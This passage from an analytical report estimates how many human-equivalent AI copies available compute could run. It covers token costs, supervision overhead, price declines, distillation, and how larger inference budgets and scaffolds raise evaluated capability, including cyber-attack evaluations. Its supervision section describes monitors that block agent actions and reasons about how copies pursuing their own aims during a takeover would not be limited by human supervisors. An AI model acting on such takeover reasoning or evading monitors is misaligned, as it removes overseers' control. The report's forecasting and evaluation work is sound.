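| End of 2026, after fourfold growth | 3.5 million | 138 trillion | 580 million | 17 to 170 million |

The bottom row is probably too high, because it uses GPT-5's token counts for models that do longer and harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough correction. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 per researcher, with at least $700 of that from the top tenth and at least $240 from the next four-tenths. OpenAI also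 reports that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour, so each eight-hour day of agent work cost at least $300, compared with $8 to $80 for a day of human-equivalent work in Epoch's figures for GPT-5.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, so $300 buys 20 million tokens. If a day of work takes that many, the 138 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2026 would support 6.9 million workers, almost exactly Epoch's number for a year earlier with a seventh of the hardware. If the newer models also needed five times as much compute per token as GPT-5, the number would fall to 1.4 million.

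This correction may well be too large. Eight hours of an agent's running time may produce more than eight hours of a person's work, and much of the bill may be for reading rather than writing. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes a study in which agents read 29 million tokens and wrote only 499,000 in each eight-hour run, for about $123. These sources differ by a factor of 40 on how many tokens an agent writes in a day, whereas the size of OpenAI's chip stock is known to within a factor of two.

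Milkweed bases its estimate on prices instead of token counts. On tasks that models could already solve, they did an hour of expert work for about $6. If an H100 costs about $12 an hour, each one could do the work of two experts at a time. The 870,000 chips that OpenAI had for running models at the end of 2025 would then do the work of 1.7 million experts at once, or 5.2 million working eight-hour days. That falls inside the range from METR's tasks, but it depends on the $12 price. At $3 an hour, the chips would do the work of 1.3 million experts working eight-hour days.

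Milkweed counted 4 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2024. They could do the work of 8 million people at once, less than 1% of a billion knowledge workers. Since chips can run 24 hours a day instead of eight, the share was about 2.4%. With the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation a year later, the share would be nearly 10% if every AI chip were used only for this work.

### What else the chips are doing

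Developers already use all this hardware for other things. Most of the 19 trillion tokens a day in Epoch's estimate were answers to OpenAI's customers. To put 7 million digital workers on its own projects, OpenAI would have had to stop serving those customers or take chips away from research.

Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. R&D had a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic uses a smaller share of its compute for customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Up to 7% went to free access, and at least 66% went to training, research and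 Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, nearly $7 for every dollar, so using those chips to run internal copies instead would be expensive. Anthropic said in the same filing that it lacked the compute to meet customer demand, yet it kept two-thirds of its compute for development. It evidently expects training and research to be worth more than the sales it turns away. Running more copies would make sense only if they were worth more than both those sales and the training and research.

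Developers can quickly move chips between some uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers increased their use of other models by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those chips moved from one kind of training to another. Running millions of copies would take different software and enough work to keep them busy, but a developer that urgently wanted more copies would not have to wait for new chips.

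### Thirty thousand agents

Companies report using far fewer AI workers than their hardware could support. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure counts only agents on its most-used internal platform, so the company's total was probably higher.

By a rough calculation, 30,000 agents would need little hardware. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, the rate that 01.me assumes for leading agents, together they would write 3 million tokens a second. Epoch's figures for OpenAI imply about 460 tokens a second per H100 equivalent, so the agents would need roughly 6,500 H100 equivalents, or about 0.5% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's models needed ten times as much compute per token as GPT-5, the share would be about 5%. The experiments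 that the agents start could use far more compute than the agents themselves.

An agent in these reports is a running program, which may do more or less than a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

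OpenAI reports how long its agents run rather than how many it has. At its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a research group of 1,000 people would have about 1,000 agents running around the clock. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time.

It is hard to tell how much all this adds to research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Kwa gives this as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

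METR later studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that AI probably caused most of the increase, and that it did so mainly by helping people rather than working alone. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check this. The speed of research also depends on experiments and computing, so a doubling doesn't show how many researchers the agents were equivalent to.

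### Supervision and failure

Epoch's calculation makes no deduction for failed attempts or for the time people spend helping the AI and checking its work. Both can be put into a simple formula. Let *n* be the number of workers the hardware supports, *p* the share of their work that succeeds, and *s* the human time that each hour's worth of work requires. The net gain in workers is

$$n(p - s)$$

With a success rate of 70% and 12 minutes of human supervision per hour of work (*s* = 0.2), 7 million digital workers provide a net gain equal to the work of 3.5 million people, but they need 1.4 million full-time supervisors. Epoch estimates that the frontier AI companies have around 10,000 staff combined, including people who do no research. If all of them supervised full-time, they could handle 50,000 digital workers, for a net gain of 25,000. More chips would not raise that number, because the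 supervisors would have no time left.

For 10,000 people to supervise 7 million digital workers, each worker could need only about 40 seconds of attention per eight-hour day. OpenAI's agents probably needed more than that on long tasks. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, but it doesn't say how long the interventions took. If half of all six-hour tasks needed five minutes of help, each worker would need more than three minutes per day on average, about five times the limit.

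Waiting for people also wastes capacity. An agent that gets stuck at night may do nothing until somebody answers in the morning. If agents could make progress only during their supervisors' eight-hour day, the 7 million would fall to 2.3 million.

Supervision to catch misbehaviour takes much less human time, because software does most of it. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Mint reports that a separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people looked at only about 50 of them.

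The discount would work differently for a takeover. Copies pursuing their own aims would not wait for approval or need people to accept their work, so the number of supervisors would no longer limit them. But they would have to find and fix mistakes themselves in tasks that would have failed without human intervention. OpenAI's figures don't separate interventions that saved a task from those where a researcher only changed the instructions, so we can't tell from them how many of the long tasks its agents could have finished alone.

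## How quickly does expensive thinking become cheap?

The estimate of 20,000 human-equivalents came with a guess at how fast that number would grow. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, a small model, about a year and a half after GPT-4. It was roughly 100 times cheaper to use and perhaps about as capable overall, so the cost of that level of ability had fallen about 20-fold per year. If the cost of expert-level AI fell as fast, the same budget would pay for 400,000 human-equivalents a year later. If it fell 50-fold, the budget would pay for a million.

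The 20-fold rate comes from a single comparison, chosen because it was striking. The savings in that case may have been unusually easy to find, so costs may usually fall more slowly. But they could also fall faster, because by then AI systems would be doing much of the research on cutting costs. And if a model can barely do expert work even when it thinks for a very long time, much of that thinking is probably wasted and could be cut.

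The calculation's author later wrote that the scarcity might last three months or less. That would take much faster progress than 50-fold a year. At that rate, 20,000 human-equivalents would become only 53,000 after three months, and an AI that started at ten times the cost of a human expert would still cost nearly four times as much. For its price to reach the human level in three months, costs would have to fall 10,000-fold a year. The three-month estimate therefore depends on expert-level AIs speeding up AI research enormously, and almost at once.

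Even if the scarcity is that short and the world soon has millions of copies, it may still matter, because falling costs also make better systems affordable. After a 50-fold fall in costs, the owner could run a million experts, or keep 20,000 workers and let each think 50 times as much. By Ord's rule of thumb, that much extra thinking is worth about 15 times the pre-training, provided it still improves the work at that level.

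### Price per token and price per task

The number of copies a budget can support depends on the price of a finished task. That price can rise even as tokens get cheaper, if newer models use more tokens per task.

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. But the median mixes very different models, with prices in the data ranging from $0.01 to $150.

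Epoch AI instead tracked the token price of models that reached a fixed benchmark score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It fell 40-fold a year for models matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch was unsure they would continue. Epoch has since said these figures are poor evidence about reasoning models because they leave out the number of tokens a model generates. Developers may also have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks.

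In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, and calculated how the price of a token changed across the whole market at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The fall came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. Developers hardly changed the prices of existing models. Half of the fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

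Zhu's and Epoch's estimates differ partly because Epoch tracked only the cheapest way to reach a given score. When Zhu did something similar, the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by 37% a year for one level and 57% for another, still far slower than Epoch's slowest case. But his levels were undemanding by July 2026, when more than 250 models in his data passed each one, up from at most 14 in January 2025.

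Zhu's estimate has its own weaknesses. He could see list prices but not discounts. Six of the benchmarks he used to put models on a common scale also showed signs that models had trained on them. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered his estimated rate of decline to about 30% a year, because the distances between models on the scale had changed.

An earlier version of the paper also claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. Zhu withdrew that result because his token counts came from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had applied to all earlier months. The data therefore could not show how a model's token use changed over time, or whether task prices rose or fell.

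Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had better data on tasks in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It fell faster at higher levels of performance, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The estimate for software engineering is 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes the possibility that costs rose.

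Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as inference gets cheaper. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch, has the longest record of task costs. It found that the cost of a given level of performance fell about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. That figure tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, o3 could score 75%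 on a set of difficult science questions for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004, a fall of roughly 725-fold in under 18 months.

That example is far above the average rate because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites figures from the Epoch report showing that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. After two years, it falls 32% a quarter, or less than 5-fold a year. The first expert-level AI would be new, so its cost might start falling at the faster rate, which would shorten any scarcity.

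Some of the early fall in price probably comes from shrinking profit margins, because the first developer to offer a new ability can charge extra until rivals catch up. Fortune (2026) reports that the prices businesses pay per token jumped when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their top models, and later came down. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% after its launch. A price cut on an existing model may reflect lower running costs, competition or both, but only lower running costs let the same chips run more copies.

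Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the measurements begin in 2023 and that benchmark questions don't cover everything AI can do. Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from doing weeks of expert research.

### From falling prices to more copies

Chips get cheaper and competition reduces profits, but neither lets an existing cluster run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking at open models, which sell for close to their operating cost because anyone can run them, and then adjusting for cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

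The table below applies these rates to the example of 20,000 human-equivalents that each cost ten times as much as a person. It assumes a constant budget and is meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Human-equivalents after a year | Months to reach human cost | Months to reach a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, software alone | 60,000 | 25 | 43 |
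| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 100,000 | 17 | 29 |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 200,000 | 12 | 20 |
| 13-fold | Roodman, average | 260,000 | 11 | 18 |
| 20-fold | GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini | 400,000 | 9 | 16 |
| 50-fold | The faster guess | 1 million | 7 | 12 |
| 75-fold | Roodman, for a new level of performance | 1.5 million | 6 | 11 |

Budgets also grow. If the developer tripled its spending on compute each year while costs fell 13-fold, it could run a million human-equivalents after 13 months instead of 18, and Karnofsky's 300 million after about two years and seven months. On measured trends, the period with fewer than a million expert-level workers would therefore last roughly one to two years rather than three months, unless AI research itself speeds up. Even the period in the slowest row is short compared with the time governments usually take to write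 and enforce new rules.

### Ord and Epoch on the cost of thinking

Ord sees inference as a lasting expense. He notes in his essay on AI agents that in the seven years from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and tokens per task about 100,000-fold. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to reason for longer, so a developer has to pay for that reasoning on every task to get the benefit, and more customers only increase the total expense.

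Someone who spends about a dollar a day on an AI subscription will not spend $1,000 a day for somewhat better answers. Once a developer has raised prices as far as it can, it can lengthen the model's thinking only as fast as tokens get cheaper. Businesses may pay far more, particularly if longer thinking lets a model finish a job worth thousands of dollars it could not do before.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepted that new abilities are expensive at first but argued that they do not stay expensive. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 to do the job, a tenfold yearly fall would bring that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's data could not show such a fall because every model he examined was among the best available when it came out, so he had no cost figures for later, cheaper models doing the same tasks.

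Epoch gave an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. The cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive, and anyone comparing token prices alone would have wrongly concluded that the cost had risen.

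The disagreement is partly about why models now use so many more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates thinking longer about the same task from doing a bigger task. GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a few hours, a few thousand times longer. If tokens per task rose 100,000-fold, adjusting for task length leaves only about a 30-fold increase. Redwood concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from inference scaling that developers can't sustain.

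People also charge more for bigger jobs, so the cost of AI should be compared with human wages. By one estimate, the best models cost about 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they can complete half the time, and this share has not risen. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's prices of $120 an hour for GPT-5 and $350 an hour for o3, even if his prices are several times too high.

Gundlach and colleagues found some support for Ord. Holding the cost of running the benchmark constant cut the rate of improvement on science questions by about half, but made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved models in those two fields without directly making them more expensive to run, which is close to the opposite of Ord's account.

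Epoch also doubts that the returns to reinforcement learning are as poor as Ord estimated, because he relied mainly on the slopes through a few points on OpenAI's o1 charts. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training o1, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

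The many-copies argument uses a fixed standard, human-level ability, so Epoch's trend determines how long human-level copies stay scarce. Ord's costs at the frontier determine how few there are at the start. Those costs also give a reason to expect that work at the limit of AI's ability will always be expensive, even when last year's best work has become cheap.

### Training on the results of long thinking

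A developer can also use long thinking during training, instead of on every task. The model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to give the resulting answers directly. The new model then reasons at length from a better starting point, the developer trains a third model on its answers, and so on. Researchers call the long reasoning "amplification", because it makes the model stronger, and they call the training "distillation".

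In an essay for Forethought, Ord describes how this worked in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Given a board position, its neural network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and who would win. On their own, these estimates were a kind of intuition. For amplification, the program also searched through possible moves and replies, running the network thousands of times before each move. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other this way. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winners of the games, and used the improved network to guide the next round of searches.

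After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Its Elo rating with search was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055.

Distillation had therefore taught the network to play like a human professional while evaluating each position only once. An owner could have run thousands of copies at that level with the compute that one copy used when searching. But the version with search was still rated 2,130 points higher, which means odds of about 200,000 to one in its favour. If language models followed the same pattern, expert-level copies would become plentiful while the most capable ones stayed scarce.

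Language models may not improve in the same way. Every game of Go has a winner, so the training had a reliable signal of which moves worked. Mathematics and programming provide a similar signal when software can check the answers. For other work, Ord suggests that a developer could generate many essays, put them through several rounds of editing and keep only those that score well for originality and accuracy, but the developer would then have to trust whatever scores them. He also notes that the cycle might fail because it stops improving early, needs a larger model at each round, or takes too many rounds or too much engineering.

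Developers already use single steps of the process. According to Epoch, they use a leading model to generate high-quality reasoning and train smaller models to imitate it, which makes each token cheaper but does not shorten the reasoning. Models have also learned to reason more briefly, and Anthropic greatly shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models also seem to be getting exponentially better at solving problems in a single pass, with no written reasoning, which is closest to what happened in Go. However, Epoch does not think reinforcement learning is driving this last trend, which may depend on larger models. None of this shows a language model improving over many rounds as AlphaGo Zero did.

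Epoch says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate how cheap real work has become. There is probably also a minimum size for a capable agent, however much distillation is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that cutting running compute tenfold takes about 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A developer that did this would need a far larger cluster to finish training in the same time, and that cluster could run 100 to 1,000 times as many copies as the original one.

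### More training for a model of the same size

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the copy count, because it adds to the training compute without adding parameters. If it makes up a share *r* of all the training compute, the earlier rule of 3*D* tokens, where *D* is the number of tokens the model read, becomes

$$\text{tokens the training compute could generate} = \frac{3D}{1-r}$$

Dean expects post-training to take up at least 90% of training compute at a leading company in 2027. At 90%, the training compute could generate ten times as many tokens. The Llama-sized example had enough hardware for 690,000 copies. To use ten times as much training compute in the same 90 days, the developer would need a cluster large enough for 6.9 million. If it kept the old cluster, training would take 900 days and the number of copies it could run at once would not change.

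Putting the same tenfold increase into pre-training by the Chinchilla recipe would raise the number of copies only about threefold. A developer that has spent months on reinforcement learning is also better prepared to run copies. During this training, the model generates huge numbers of attempts at tasks, so the developer already has the software to run it on a large scale.

But the model comes out of this training writing longer chains of thought. If it has to write *k* times as many tokens for each piece of work, the example becomes

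$$\text{human-equivalents} = \frac{690{,}000}{(1-r)\,k}$$

If *r* is 90%, a tenfold increase in thinking exactly cancels the gain. If thinking instead increases 30-fold, as Ord found in one comparison of an ordinary model and its reasoning successor, the larger cluster would replace 230,000 workers, a third of the original number. If Epoch is right that reinforcement learning has become more efficient, a developer could reach human level with less of it, so the first human-level model would arrive sooner, on a smaller cluster with room for fewer copies.

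### Rising demand for chips

Demand for chips could slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

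Epoch AI also warns of a possible compute crunch, particularly for agents with long contexts. It expects that a crunch would raise the price of the most capable models, and that users unwilling to pay it would move to smaller ones. Expert-level AI would also push up chip rents. If a chip can do work worth $300 an hour, companies will bid up its rent until most of the profit goes to the chip's owner. If better software cuts the compute per task tenfold in a year but chip rents triple, the cost per task falls only about threefold.

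For a takeover, physical capacity matters more than price. Higher rents would change who can afford copies, but a chip can run the same number whether it rents for $3 an hour or $30, and a developer that owns its chips could run the copies itself if it was willing to give up the rent. Capacity is also growing fast. Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could hold 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

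Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents, a measure that also takes account of memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If this growth continues, a developer's share of the capacity stays the same, and software keeps improving threefold a year, the developer's 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million in about 18 months, regardless of chip prices.

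## Can a model become more capable after release?

A model's parameters stay the same after release, but people can change how much computation it uses and what software they run it with. A model that failed a task in pre-release tests may therefore succeed a year later, without further training, because somebody lets it think for longer. Longer runs also need a good scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Without one, a model may lose track of what it has done and waste the extra tokens.

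Cheaper computation then makes large budgets routine. Most of the steep price falls of recent years came from new models that did the same work for less, so they help less here than one might expect. Epoch AI's rate for chips alone is 49% more computation per dollar each year, and at that rate it takes nearly six years for a budget ten times as large to cost the same as the original. A price cut can work much faster. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, its users could buy five times as many tokens from the same model for the same money.

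Further training is a separate matter. It changes the parameters and so produces a different model, even if the developer keeps the name.

### Cyber tests with larger budgets

The best evidence comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators used to stop attempts early to save money, which made little difference to the results because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes what happened when AISI and Irregular, which runs similar tests, let models work for much longer.

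AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long record with a summary so that the model can continue within its context limit. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Their success rate followed the familiar logarithmic pattern, rising by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve roughly an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

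*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 of these tasks, with five attempts at each. The models ranged from o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the study counted a model as improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a gain of about 0.3 points from the last doubling was enough.

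AISI also measures time horizons, but for an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the best models rises from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For one recent model, it rises from 40 minutes to four hours. A long task takes an agent more tokens than a short one, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

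The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the two-hour figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the length of the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The best models already solve nearly all of those six under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote there that success rates without this cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It's fairly safe to conclude that a larger budget lengthens the horizon a great deal, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

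### A simulated attack on a company network

Capture-the-flag tasks test single skills. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, with 100 million tokens per attempt, was the first model to finish, in three attempts out of ten. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

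No model that AISI tested has finished this exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed a second exercise that the earlier version could not. This gain came from a change in the model, so it doesn't count as a gain from a larger budget. With only ten attempts per version, luck may explain part of the increase from three to six.

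AISI found that the earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further. For the newer version, McFadyen and colleagues found that the average number of completed steps had levelled off before that point, high but short of all 32. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in that comparison, had also levelled off, probably because it was not capable enough to get further. The other three were still improving.

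These results may not carry over to a well-defended network. The simulated company had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real defenders could notice a long series of failed attempts and respond, so extra tokens might help an attacker less. The model also received confirmation when it succeeded in the cyber tests, although an attacker can often see that for itself.

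### Other kinds of work

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five other benchmarks with larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget, or over the largest published budget where these vary.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
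| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large and the study less than doubled them. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Performance levelled off more clearly on HealthBench, where more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computation does little when an agent gets weak or no feedback on its work.

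The gains also depended on how the study scored answers. A model could submit many answers in one attempt, and any correct one counted. In half of the attempts, the model also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer would benefit less than the 15.5-point gain suggests. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

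Newer models generally reached higher scores at large token budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, and less because they used fewer tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that cyber time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If this pattern continues, tests with small budgets will miss more of each new model's ability than they did of the previous model's.

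### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

A change of scaffold can also raise a model's score without extra tokens. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle benchmark that o3 did well on, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds, or "harnesses". The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

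With the lower-scoring "Standard" harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI had found in July that these features made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score to 38.3% and cut output tokens sixfold. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests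 of Astra later supported this finding.

Astra's two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points to about 80. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
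| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The reasoning setting made a large difference with the Standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter. TNW also criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

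A better harness can make each copy of a model more capable and also leave room for more copies. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so the same hardware could play about twice as many games. Longer thinking also makes each copy more capable, but means fewer copies can run.

However, Astra did not improve after release in this example, because OpenAI's customers could use the same features from the start. ARC Prize left them out of the Standard harness to compare all developers' models under the same conditions. The two scores are evidence of how much a test can miss when its scaffold differs from the one people will use.

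A closer example of a gain after release comes from a scaffold built outside the company that made the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-source scaffold raised an ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. The scaffold also saves memories and skills from one run to the next, so an agent can build up know-how while its parameters stay the same. The score is the developers' own result. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a scaffold may help much less with open-ended work.

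### What a failed task rules out

If a model fails a dangerous task in a test with budget *B*, the result applies to that model with that budget and scaffold, and doesn't limit what the model could do with a budget of 100*B*. A success is more informative, because a user with a larger budget could do at least as well by stopping at the same point.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If that rate held, the model would succeed about 41% of the time with 200 million tokens, 100 times the original budget. It might also level off at 30%, and someone who had tested the model only at 2 million tokens couldn't know which would happen.

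The cost of a hundredfold increase depends on how many tasks the user has. AISI's average was $10 for an attempt with up to 50 million tokens, so an attempt a hundred times as long would cost about $1,000. A criminal group could pay that for a few valuable targets, and a government could pay it for thousands, but it would be far too expensive for most everyday work.

Hardware sets a similar limit. If the model had to generate every token in an attempt, the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 would be enough for 380,000 attempts a day of 50 million tokens each, or 3,800 of 5 billion. The true number of attempts would be higher, because agents read far more tokens than they write. Even so, a developer could give this much extra thinking to only a small fraction of a large population of copies.

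### Testing beyond the expected budget

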